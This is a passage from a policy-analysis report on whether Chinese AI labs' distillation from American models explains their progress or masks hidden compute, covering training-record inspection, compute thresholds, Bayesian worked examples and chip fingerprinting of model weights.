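An independent laboratory that started g points behind and improves at the same pace scores F(t) − g. If d is five months and g is 5.8 points, the two laboratories always have the same score. Independent laboratories might well keep pace, because they all benefit from better chips and published methods. scaling01 calculates similar rates of improvement for Moonshot (13.8 points a year) and OpenAI (14.3).

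A change in the frontier's pace could distinguish between the two explanations, but the changes so far fit both. American progress sped up from about 6 points a year to about 14 with the first reasoning models, and DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview. DeepSeek could have learned from o1's answers, or only from the news that long reasoning worked. The gap can also narrow without any Chinese progress if American laboratories hold back their strongest models, as scaling01 suspects OpenAI and Anthropic were doing in July 2026 because of legal uncertainty about releasing them.

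A distilled model can pass its teacher even when the gap is steady. According to Interconnects, Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. K3 beat every other model tested at front-end coding, so it was better at that skill than whatever teacher it had.

### The dispute over how much distillation matters

The American agencies call distillation the core of the accused companies' development. ByteDance's position gives this claim some support, because the company is rich and reportedly did not distill, yet fell behind smaller companies that allegedly did. Comparing the accused companies with each other is evidence against it, because MiniMax should have done much better than it did if distillation were the core.

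Lambert thinks that distillation's share of final performance is shrinking. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers used to supply most of the improvement over the base model, but laboratories now get much more from reinforcement learning. But in Interconnects he assumed longer exchanges than Epoch AI does, estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, and wrote that this could meaningfully improve a model. He also warned, consistent with MiniMax's results, that a teacher's data can make a student worse and that using it well is a research problem.

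The comparisons cannot confirm that the share is shrinking, because an index score does not separate the stages of training. ByteDance's internal debates are mild evidence against a shrinking share. By Luo's account, support for distillation inside Seed grew between early 2025 and mid-2026, although Lambert's argument implies that distillation was becoming less useful over that period. Support may instead have grown because the researchers became more worried about falling behind.

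Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, says the effect of distillation is oversold. In Millidge's account, laboratories mostly use a teacher model's answers as a "cold start", which gives the new model enough early success for reinforcement learning to build on. The large gains then come from the new model's own attempts at problems with checkable answers. A cold start is convenient but not essential, since DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 from its base model by reinforcement learning alone. Zyphra itself distils from other models because this is far cheaper than paying people to write examples.

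If the reported ban held, Seed 2.0's sixth place is decent evidence for Millidge's view, because it means a laboratory can get close to the frontier without training on rivals' answers. Millidge's claim that losing access would not hamper Chinese laboratories much is less certain. Zhang expected abstaining to slow ByteDance down, and in DeepSeek's experiment on Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning alone produced a much weaker model than training on R1's answers did.

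Millidge also argues that Western laboratories do much the same thing with people, by paying experts through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories before writing about distillation in his newsletter Interconnected, explains the practice mainly by China's lack of a comparable industry. One team told him that the Chinese data vendors it tried were poor. Xu therefore sees distillation as a shortcut for laboratories that lack good data. He expects independent laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to need it most, and those inside large technology companies to need it less because they can use data from the rest of the business.

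Later accusations fit this division badly. Xu listed Alibaba and Xiaomi among the companies with data of their own, but Anthropic has since accused both of distillation, and it attributes the largest alleged campaign to Alibaba. ByteDance also has plenty of its own data, yet its researchers kept asking for permission to distil. The data these companies hold, such as videos and shopping records, may be a poor substitute for written reasoning about code.

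Xu predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback, because a data industry is much easier to build than advanced chipmaking equipment. No event has tested this, because the export controls on Fable were brief and the companies named in February apparently kept some access. ByteDance is the closest to a test case, and it was still behind more than three years after its first rule.

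### Chinese models as teachers

Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now also build products on Chinese open models. The clearest cases of American developers using Chinese models as teachers come from open research, where developers disclose their methods. The later version of s1 was trained on R1's outputs, and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 uses data from OpenThoughts, which preferred QwQ-32B as a teacher.

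Strong open models make it harder to show that a Chinese laboratory depends on closed American ones. If Zhang had accepted the compromise, Seed could have learned from K3 without any American company having a record of it. Lambert expects this ambiguity to weaken the argument that Chinese laboratories need Claude or GPT, since they could learn from a good open model instead.

The dependence could also be indirect. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, a laboratory that learns from K3 gets some of Claude's ability. Blocking that laboratory's access to Claude would not prevent this, because K3's weights are already public. A cut-off today would therefore be a weaker test of distillation than one in 2024, when open models were further behind and a laboratory without access to the best closed models had no teacher nearly as good.

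## What inspected training records could show

A laboratory's records would show which text it trained on. An inspector could use them to repeat part of the training without a foreign model's text and see what changed. No international agreement yet gives anyone the right to carry out such an inspection, but researchers have worked out much of how one might be done.

### Checking a declared training run

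During training, the laboratory computes a hash, a short string derived from a file, for each batch of data and each checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model), and gives the hashes to the inspector. The hashes don't reveal the files, but changing a file changes its hash, so the laboratory can't substitute a cleaner dataset once a dispute begins. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists other records to handle the same way, including the training code, random seeds, type of chip, and start and end times.

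The inspector then picks neighbouring checkpoints at random, re-runs the training between them and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Randomness in the hardware normally causes small differences. Repeating 1% of DeepSeek-V3's final run would take about 28,000 GPU-hours, or $56,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

A match does not prove that the training was honest, because a laboratory might submit "training" code that copies finished weights hidden in the data (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). *SciCheck* (2026) reports that researchers have shown an adversary can forge records that pass this kind of check using fewer resources than honest training would need. Baker and colleagues would therefore require random starting weights and a random data order, and would test whether each checkpoint has memorised the text it saw last. The data order cannot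 be random when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in much reinforcement learning.

The inspector also needs somewhere to run these tests. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a data centre that both sides trust, which they say would be difficult to achieve. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting side supplies and guards the chips, while the inspected state watches the exits and limits how much information leaves. Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the facility, but *OVIG* (2026) describes them as still too costly for routine training of large models.

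Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a cheaper way to keep honest records. Their software records a fingerprint of the model and its data at every update, and replays a random 1% of updates. On a model with 2 billion parameters, it slowed training by at most 19%. If a laboratory falsifies k updates, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

The chance of detection is 95% for 300 secret updates. But a set of 1,000 reasoning traces, the number that was enough for s1, takes only 63 updates in batches of 16, so a single secret pass over it would go undetected slightly more than half the time. The practical version of the software also relies on a program that runs on the trainer's own machines and that the trainer supposedly can't forge. This is a weak basis for trusting a state, though it may be reasonable for academics competing on a leaderboard.

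### What the proposals cover

Baker and colleagues discuss synthetic data (text written by a model) partly as a way to cheat, since a laboratory could design it to make a false training record look real. They also suggest that a laboratory should be able to show where a random sample of its data came from, by pointing to the text's place in a public dataset, asking the supplier to confirm the source or, for synthetic data, producing the program that generated it. Their appendices on re-running and on data checks do not mention distillation. The summary of Scher and Thiergart's proposals mentions neither distilled nor synthetic data.

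A laboratory that trained on text from a closed foreign model could not prove the text's origin by producing the program that generated it. If it had used Claude, for example, it could show the inspector the code that sent the requests, but not Claude itself. The inspector would need Anthropic to confirm that the text came from its model.

Inspections could also miss small amounts of distilled text. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for months. They would expect to verify that 90% of a leading model's training data followed a rule, but not necessarily that all of it did. The text that Moonshot may have collected from Claude would be less than 0.2% of Kimi K2's training data, so a check on 90% of the data could miss it all.

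Some proposals would not require inspecting data. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that each group can run models for users but can't join a large training run. This could enforce a limit on large runs, but one group of 128 H100s could still fine-tune DeepSeek's largest Qwen student in about 14 hours.

### Measuring the gain from a foreign teacher

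An inspector interested in distillation should sample the fine-tuning data separately. For example, a state might declare a student model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 800,000 examples containing 4.3 billion tokens, the size of the set DeepSeek used for its own student models.

1. The inspector draws 2,000 examples at random from the committed list and finds that 300 match a foreign model's answers. The foreign share is then 15%, give or take 1.6 percentage points.
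2. If those examples are of average length, the full set contains between about 580 and 710 million foreign tokens.
3. In the secure facility, the inspector fine-tunes the base model on the full set, and again with the foreign text removed.
4. The inspector tests both models on the same benchmarks. The difference in their scores is the gain from the foreign text.

The accuracy of the count depends on the method of recognising text from foreign models. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of examples would flag about 20 of the 2,000 even if none were foreign, so it could not establish a very small share. The commitments don't help because they fix the content of the text but don't identify its source.

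Removing the foreign answers also leaves the second model with less text to learn from, which could by itself lower its score. A fairer comparison would replace them with answers to the same questions from the laboratory's own model. The difference in scores would then measure what the foreign model added beyond the laboratory's next best option.

Fine-tuning each version three times, to average out chance, would take about 10,000 GPU-hours, or $21,000. But most leading models also go through reinforcement learning, which might shrink or increase the gain. Repeating a stage the size of R1's reasoning training for both versions would cost about $600,000.

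The number of benchmark questions limits how precisely the inspector could measure the gain from foreign text. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the difference between two models that score around 60% has a standard error of about five points, so the inspector would need many more questions. If a larger test showed a reliable gain of six points, that would equal the gain from roughly tripling the training compute, based on Epoch AI's trend of 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

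The result would probably miss some of the foreign model's influence. If that model graded the student's attempts, it may have left no text in the data. The laboratory's own models may also have learned from it before they wrote training examples, and those examples would stay in both versions of the data.

For these checks, the state would have to bring its base model, training data and code into the facility, and these are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets. The inspector would need to take out only the foreign share and the two sets of scores. Some checks might require less disclosure. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proposals to certify statistical properties of a dataset without revealing any examples. Those properties might include the share of data from a given source, if the labels were reliable. Either way, the results could confirm that the laboratory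 had broken a provider's terms, so it might prefer to remain under suspicion.

### How compute limits count the teacher

An agreement that limits training compute has to specify whose compute counts. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra obligations. For a distilled model, the total excludes the compute used to train the teacher model but includes the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, unless those answers are publicly available. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

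The table below applies these rules to a student with as many active parameters and training tokens as Kimi K2. The teacher is the hypothetical one used earlier, with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens.

| Compute | FLOP | Counts towards the student's total? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training the student | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Generating 1 trillion tokens of the teacher's answers | 2.0 × 10²³ | Yes, including discarded answers |
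| Fine-tuning the student on the best 100 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²² | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | No |

The student's total is 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the threshold, although its teacher exceeds the threshold. The generated answers add little to the student's total, and the teacher would have to write about 35 trillion tokens to push it over the threshold. That is almost 30 times the highest estimate for Alibaba's alleged campaign.

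A laboratory that uses a closed model would also struggle to calculate the second row, because it doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has. The Commission asks for estimates that are within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. If the laboratory downloads a public set of reasoning traces, the second row is zero. The guidelines also exempt the training of reward models, so the compute used to train a grader on a foreign model's verdicts wouldn't count.

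The treatment of weights is stricter. A developer that starts from another model's weights must include the compute used to train them, as in Epoch AI's database. Although the compute used to train a teacher model is not counted, the Commission can still designate the student model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, whatever its compute.

New York's original AI safety law, the RAISE Act, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to models distilled from them. But the distillation clause applied only if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). At $2 per GPU-hour, the compute for fine-tuning DeepSeek's largest Qwen student would have cost about $3,500. The clause would not have covered a model like that even if its teacher had exceeded the 10²⁶ limit.

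Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York removed the clause in March 2026. The amended law follows California's, which keeps the limit of 10²⁶ operations and counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The definition does not mention the teacher's training. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is five times this limit, and the higher estimate for Kimi K3 is about a fifth of it. A laboratory could therefore train a model of K3's size on the answers of one like Grok 4 and stay well below the limit.

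### Providers' records as evidence

The inspector in the example above had to recognise a foreign model's answers, and the provider's records are the most direct way to do that. The American companies have so far published counts and descriptions instead of the records. Even complete logs would not be conclusive, because a provider can use its model to generate convincing exchanges at any time.

Commitments could also show that a provider didn't invent answers for a dispute. The provider would hash each answer as it sends it and deposit the hashes with an outside body before any dispute arises. Both companies could then bring their records to a secure facility, where software would compare them and release only the number of matches. Liu and Sharma's system already lets a verifier check whether a particular piece of text was in the training data.

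Exact matching would miss answers that the laboratory had translated or rewritten, as the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers did with o1's. It would also catch answers that ordinary customers had posted online and the laboratory had collected from the web. The inspector should therefore count only answers that went to suspicious accounts and never appeared in public. Many such matches would be strong evidence that the laboratory had trained on the provider's answers, which the provider's logs alone can't show.

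Baker and colleagues leave open which organisations should verify an agreement, but they point to two models from nuclear arms control: inspections by an international agency, and direct inspections of each other by the United States and the Soviet Union. An agency seems the better choice to run the comparison, because the US government has accused the Chinese laboratories and the Chinese government has rejected the accusations. An agreement that limits China's compute would also have to oblige American companies to cooperate, since they hold the records.

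Customers' privacy is a harder constraint. Usage records can contain medical data or state secrets, and some providers let customers choose to have nothing stored. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to store less, but they had in mind a company proving its own compliance, and most of their suggestions would work badly against distillation:

- **Deleting records after a few days.** In its June letter, Anthropic dated Alibaba's alleged campaign from 22 April to 5 June, so much of the evidence could be gone before anyone noticed a pattern.
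- **Letting customers keep their own logs.** The suspected laboratory would then hold the evidence against itself.
- **Exempting small users.** Anthropic's June count works out at about 26 exchanges per account per day, so each account could look small.

Storing only hashes would protect customers better, since a hash reveals very little about a long answer. But the provider would need the original text to settle a challenge, so it might have to keep full records of suspicious accounts, some of which could belong to innocent customers.

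An inspector could most strongly prove that a model wrote a particular answer by running the model again on the same request and getting the same words. Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is feasible if the provider controls several sources of randomness. But in some models, an answer depends on which other requests the chips were processing at the same time. The inspector would then need those requests too, and they may belong to unrelated customers. The provider would also have to bring its model's weights into a facility that the accused state helps to guard. An American company would probably refuse, and its government might forbid it.

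## Whether distillation imitates or conceals hidden compute

Without inspections of this kind, an observer has to judge from outside whether a state has hidden compute. A laboratory can use a foreign model's answers and uncounted chips at the same time, so proof of one does not rule out the other. That leaves four cases to consider: distillation alone, hidden compute alone, both, or neither.

| Case | What would explain a surprisingly capable model |
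| --- | --- |
| Neither | Better methods, copied ideas, stolen weights or a mistake in the estimates |
| Distillation only | Compute that a foreign company spent on the teacher |
| Hidden compute only | Chips or training runs that observers have not counted |
| Both | The teacher's compute and the uncounted chips together |

Stolen weights would give a laboratory the benefit of foreign compute without distillation. In *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia, could not determine whether DeepSeek had stolen weights, but judged it unlikely because there were no secondary signs of theft.

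### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that an observer starts with a 40% chance of neither, 40% of distillation only, 10% of hidden compute only and 10% of both. The chance of hidden compute is then 20%. The observer makes three discoveries about a new model:

1. It performs as though it had ten times its known compute.
2. It carries a foreign teacher's fingerprint.
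3. It is more capable than every teacher available to its developer.

The observer estimates how likely each discovery would be in each of the four cases, and multiplies each case's running figure by that likelihood. The chance of hidden compute is the sum of the figures for the last two cases divided by the sum of all four.

| Case | Prior | Tenfold gap | Fingerprint | Beyond every teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
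| Neither | 0.4 | × 0.05 = 0.02 | × 0.2 = 0.004 | × 0.2 = 0.0008 |
| Distillation only | 0.4 | × 0.3 = 0.12 | × 0.9 = 0.108 | × 0.1 = 0.0108 |
| Hidden compute only | 0.1 | × 0.6 = 0.06 | × 0.2 = 0.012 | × 0.5 = 0.006 |
| Both | 0.1 | × 0.8 = 0.08 | × 0.9 = 0.072 | × 0.5 = 0.036 |
| Total | 1 | 0.28 | 0.196 | 0.0536 |
| Chance of hidden compute | 20% | 0.14 ÷ 0.28 = 50% | 0.084 ÷ 0.196 = 43% | 0.042 ÷ 0.0536 = 78% |

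The fingerprint is strong evidence of distillation, raising its probability from 71% to 92%. The probability of hidden compute falls only slightly, from 50% to 43%. Hidden compute without distillation becomes much less likely (21% to 6%), but the combination of the two becomes more likely (29% to 37%), which offsets part of the fall.

The result depends heavily on the priors. The table below keeps all the likelihoods the same.

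| Priors (neither, distillation only, hidden only, both) | Chance of hidden compute at the start | After the gap | After the fingerprint | After ability beyond every teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.475, 0.475, 0.025, 0.025 | 5% | 17% | 14% | 43% |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 20% | 50% | 43% | 78% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 50% | 80% | 75% | 94% |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 20% | 46% | 18% | 51% |
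| 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0.2 | 20% | 53% | 56% | 86% |

In the last two rows, the observer starts with the same 20% chance of hidden compute but makes opposite assumptions about whether laboratories with hidden chips also distil. If they never do, the fingerprint lowers the chance of hidden compute from 46% to 18%. If every laboratory with hidden chips also distils, the fingerprint raises the chance slightly. An observer therefore needs a view on whether laboratories that hide chips also tend to distil, and cannot get it from the overall chance of hidden compute.

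The 78% is probably too high even with these invented numbers, because multiplying the likelihoods assumes the three discoveries are independent within each case. The compute gap and the comparison with teachers both come from benchmark scores, so a developer that tuned its model to popular benchmarks would inflate both.

### Where the priors could come from

The prior probability of hidden compute should depend partly on how many chips are unaccounted for. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, observers can identify which companies own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced, and could probably do the same for many of the other 4.5 million. The remaining chips, about a million, are a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This bound does little to lower the prior, because 1% of that million could be enough for a run large enough to close the gap between R1 and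 o1.

Evidence of smuggling is a more direct indication of hidden compute. Epoch AI uses court indictments and press investigations to estimate how much compute has been smuggled into China. Smuggled chips must be diverted from the legitimate supply chain and then sold, so Epoch makes one estimate from evidence of diversion and another from evidence of resale. One of its leads is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported from Nvidia. An observer who adds estimated smuggling to a country's known compute should lower the prior for hidden compute accordingly, to avoid counting the same chips twice.

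Distillation should have a higher prior probability than hidden compute. Interconnects argues that getting access to a banned API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up.

### Observations that separate the two causes

A laboratory cannot learn from a model before it has access to that model, so gains from distillation should appear only after the teacher model's release, whereas a secret training run could finish at any time. If a model's coding ability had been flat and then jumped three months after a much better foreign coding model came out, distillation would be the more likely cause. But a release also spreads ideas, which can produce gains without distillation. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI announcing o1. A laboratory may also receive new chips at about the same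 time as it gains access to a new teacher, in which case the timing fits both causes.

The level at which the gains stop is also evidence, because imitation alone should bring a student close to its teacher's level, whereas extra compute has no such limit. But a student can pass its teacher through reinforcement learning, because it then learns from its own successes. It can also learn mathematics from one teacher and coding from another, and get a higher average score than either. An observer who thinks this is common should raise the likelihood for "distillation only" in the final step of the example. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces the final probability of hidden compute from 78% to 56%. Gains that stop at the teacher's level don't rule out hidden compute either, because a state might have hidden only enough chips to catch up.

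A provider's logs show what a laboratory asked about. If it asked only about coding and its own model improved only at coding, distillation is a good explanation, because a larger pre-training run should improve the model more widely, including its recall of obscure facts. But a company that prioritized coding in its own training could produce the same pattern. According to CNAS, Chinese models come closer to American ones on benchmarks of science, mathematics and software than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, which could reflect either distillation or the companies' priorities. Hidden chips can also produce narrow gains if the laboratory uses them for reinforcement learning on coding.

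Distillation can also cause gains outside the queried areas. CNAS points out that the foreign provider's chips generate the data, which frees the laboratory's own chips for other projects. A laboratory that gets its coding data from Claude could use the chip time it saves to improve its model's medical knowledge, and nobody could trace that improvement to distillation from any log.

It also matters whether the laboratory collected enough text. Lambert says that fine-tuning sets have typically contained around a million prompts, and Interconnects puts Olmo 3's at 20 billion tokens. A laboratory that collected far less would have difficulty attributing a broad improvement to distillation. For this reason, Interconnects expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude to have a negligible effect on V4. However, a small set of good reasoning traces can help a great deal, as s1 showed with 1,000.

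The counts may also be incomplete, because each provider sees only its own traffic. For example, customers can use Claude through Amazon's cloud service, and CNAS notes that Amazon promises not to share their requests or the model's answers with the developer. A low count from Anthropic alone is therefore much weaker evidence against distillation than a low count from every company that hosts Claude. If the teacher is an open-weight model run on the distiller's own hardware, no provider can count the requests.

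The base model may be the most useful thing to test. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers happens after pre-training, so it cannot explain a base model that is already better than its compute would predict. An observer with the base model's weights could measure how well it predicts ordinary text and compare it with base models of known compute. If it did unusually well for its reported compute, the developer must have had better methods, better data or more compute than it reported.

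This inference fails if the laboratory trained on a teacher's text before fine-tuning. Beren Millidge, who thinks people overrate distillation, nevertheless writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that text from leading models is especially helpful when developers add it before fine-tuning, even partway through pre-training. A laboratory with access to an open teacher's probabilities could also distil throughout pre-training. Its base model would then be better than expected from its compute, even if the laboratory had no hidden chips.

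### Evidence of the chips themselves

None of these observations detects a chip. In April 2025, NSDPI argued that working back from a finished model to the hardware is slow, expensive and inconclusive, and that power use, materials and staffing are better clues. A researcher has since found a way to get some information about the hardware from the model's weights.

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, relies on traces of a model's random starting weights that survive training. The researcher, Will DePue, searched for the starting configuration and type of chip that would reproduce those weights. The method identified the right hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

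DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 matched Nvidia's older Hopper chips. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 matched the newer Blackwell generation, which companies may not export to China without an American licence. The only alternative DePue could identify was specially configured AMD hardware, which he excluded for V4-Flash and considered very unlikely for the others. The method identifies the chip that created the starting weights, but it does not prove that the company trained the model on the same kind of chip, or show where the chips were or how the company got them.

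This gives technical support to allegations that American officials had already made. In December 2025, Nvidia dismissed a press report that DeepSeek was training on smuggled Blackwells (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims 'Far-Fetched'*). Two months later, a senior official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia, and had also distilled American models (Reuters, 2026, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). In July, Kratsios made both accusations about Kimi K3. He said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, a type of Blackwell, and had used others in Thailand (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

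If these accusations are right, V4 and K3 are examples of "both". But the chips don't explain any of the models' unexplained capability, because that gap comes from parameters and training tokens, and training on 33 trillion tokens takes the same number of operations on a Blackwell as on a Hopper. DePue's estimate that K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months is calculated from the size of the model and its training data, so it isn't evidence that Moonshot did more training than outsiders had assumed.

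K3 also shows that a laboratory having enough known chips for a training run is weak evidence that it used only those chips. Moonshot seemed to have enough Hopper-class chips for the run, but it appears to have used Blackwells anyway.

Results for other companies suggest that distillation and restricted chips do not always go together. MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, moved to Blackwell with M3. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and StepFun, which have faced similar accusations, all matched Hopper. Ant Group, which the three American agencies did not name in their September advisory, released a Blackwell model in October. MiniMax-M3 scored only one point higher than its predecessor on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so even a laboratory that apparently had both Claude's answers and restricted chips could make little progress.

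Evading American export law also differs from hiding chips from an international inspector. No agreement required China to declare these chips, and a company can hide its purchases from its own government as well as a foreign one.

### The case of DeepSeek-R1

R1 seems to have used a tenth of the training compute that o1 did, a gap of 1 on the logarithmic scale. If DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's outputs, distillation would explain part of this gap. The table shows how much of the gap remains under different assumptions about how much compute distillation saved.

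| Saving from distillation | Part of the gap covered | Gap left | As a ratio of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold | 0.30 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Fourfold | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Eightfold | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.25 |

The fourfold saving is the closest to the experiments with R1's own students. It leaves R1 with 2.5 times less compute than expected, but this remainder is smaller than the error. Suppose that the compute estimates for R1 and o1 may each be wrong by a factor of three, and the saving by a factor of two. In logarithms, the combined error is

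√(0.48² + 0.48² + 0.30²) ≈ 0.74

The remaining gap is then 0.4 ± 0.74 orders of magnitude, or a ratio between about 0.5 and 14. That range includes 1, which would leave nothing to explain, as well as ratios that would fit a large secret run. If the o1 estimate is as uncertain as its "speculative" label implies, even the original gap may not exist.

It is unclear whether DeepSeek had this saving. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, and DeepSeek denies copying them. DeepSeek also denies adding synthetic data to V3's base model, but that denial does not cover the examples used to fine-tune V3. R1 reused some of those examples, according to a company statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. The Stanford researchers gave DeepSeek a score of zero for disclosing how it acquired its data.

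NSDPI says DeepSeek probably distilled a model such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, mainly because the alternative was to pay people for expensive feedback on the model's answers. This argument rests on incentives, and it applies more to general chatbot behaviour than to the reasoning that made R1 unusual. Without distillation, better methods would have to account for more of the gap, which is possible because other laboratories also built reasoning models with several times less compute than o1.

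The evidence about chips does not indicate a secret training run. V3's weights match Hopper hardware, which is consistent with DeepSeek's account of using H800s, but the method cannot distinguish H800s from banned H100s. NSDPI calculated that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on the 2,048 H800s it declared, and found no technical evidence that the company had evaded export controls. An earlier NSDPI brief, *Deepseek's Achivements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), calls the reports of 50,000 Hopper chips unsubstantiated.

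A secret run would not necessarily have needed secret chips, however. According to the same brief, High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the United States restricted them. At a peak of 312 trillion operations a second each and 40% utilisation, those chips could have performed the missing 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in about 11 months, though this would have occupied the whole cluster. There is no evidence that DeepSeek used them this way.

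R1 therefore justifies much less suspicion than the tenfold gap in the worked example. Given the errors, the gap might be only 1.5 times as likely with hidden compute as without it. That would raise a 20% prior to

(0.2 × 1.5) ÷ (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8) ≈ 27%

The figure of 1.5 is a judgement, but with errors this large, it is hard to defend a much higher one from R1's performance alone.

### False accusation and false reassurance

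If observers accuse a state of secret training when its laboratory only distilled a foreign model, they may destroy an agreement that the state was keeping. The state would also struggle to prove its innocence, because its best evidence would be training records that could incriminate the laboratory.

If states distrust each other, mistaking a distilled model for the product of a hidden project could lead to an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses a regime in which states deter one another from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. It argues that early agreements against secrecy may be critical to such a regime, because without them countries may not trust each other to refrain from undetectable projects.

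Mistaking distillation for hidden compute also leads to the wrong policy. Tighter chip controls would do little to stop a laboratory from buying a foreign model's answers, and Reuters warned in November 2026 that distillation could make American chip controls less effective. Allen describes how many commentators instead took DeepSeek's efficiency as proof that export controls had failed. Anthropic objects that such conclusions overlook what the laboratories took from American models.

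Accepting a false claim of distillation gives a cheating state more time before others detect it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building enforcement devices into AI chips, models two states that each choose whether to keep an agreement. Under one set of assumptions, including a 10% chance of catastrophe without cooperation, the agreement is stable as long as neither state thinks cheating would give it more than a 74% chance of winning the race. Fast detection keeps that chance down, so cheating becomes more attractive if other states accept "we distilled it" each time a surprising model appears.

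An observer can weigh the two errors with a simple rule. Let p be the chance of hidden compute, A the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of missing a real violation. Accusing the state has the lower expected cost when

p > A ÷ (A + M)

If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold for accusing is 50%. In the worked example, the observer would hold back after the fingerprint (43%) and accuse after the comparison with teachers (78%). If a missed violation is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%, which was the prior. The observer would then be at the threshold for accusing the state before seeing any evidence.

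The rule gives this result because it offers only two choices. A confidential question or a routine inspection does far less harm than an accusation if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, so a much lower probability can justify it. Scher and Thiergart describe one such check, in which a data centre records what its chips did and inspectors confirm that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. This check works whether or not the laboratory distilled. It covers only known chips, so Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret buildings.

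For chips that have already escaped such tracking, Wasil and colleagues recommend combining several methods, since a state has to evade each one differently. It could put a data centre underground to hide it from satellites and pump its heat into a lake, but it would still need electricity, chips, money and staff who keep quiet. Distillation cannot imitate this kind of evidence, because a foreign model's answers do not use the state's electricity.

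### Distillation as a cover

A state might deliberately use distillation to conceal hidden compute. It could let its laboratories distil openly, or train a model on a few foreign answers to leave a fingerprint, so that observers see no need to look for hidden chips. Leaving a fingerprint would take little data. A thousand everyday answers from Claude were enough to make one base model call itself Claude half the time, and a statistical test could identify a teacher from only 32 training examples.

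If a state with hidden compute always planted a fingerprint, the fingerprint would tell an observer almost nothing about hidden compute. In the worked example, its likelihood under "hidden compute only" would rise from 0.2 to 0.9. The chance of hidden compute would then become

(0.054 + 0.072) ÷ (0.004 + 0.108 + 0.054 + 0.072) ≈ 53%

compared with 50% before the observer found the fingerprint. An observer who suspects this strategy should therefore give no credit for a fingerprint that is easy to plant. Proof that a laboratory collected billions of tokens and gained a measured amount from them would be much harder to fake, but it still would not rule out "both".

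There is no documented case of a state using distillation in this way. The closest is the American official's prediction in February 2026 that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of its Blackwell chips. That would conceal the hardware without planting evidence of distillation. If DeepSeek tried this, it failed, since DePue found signs of Blackwell in the weights of both V4 models.

China's public statements do not fit the strategy well either. A government that wanted to use distillation as an alibi would have to admit to it, at least tacitly. The commerce ministry defended the technique as common and neutral, as Chen and Li report, but it also called the American allegations groundless. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed them as smears. The alibi would not have worked on Washington anyway,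 because American officials accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of both distilling and using banned chips.
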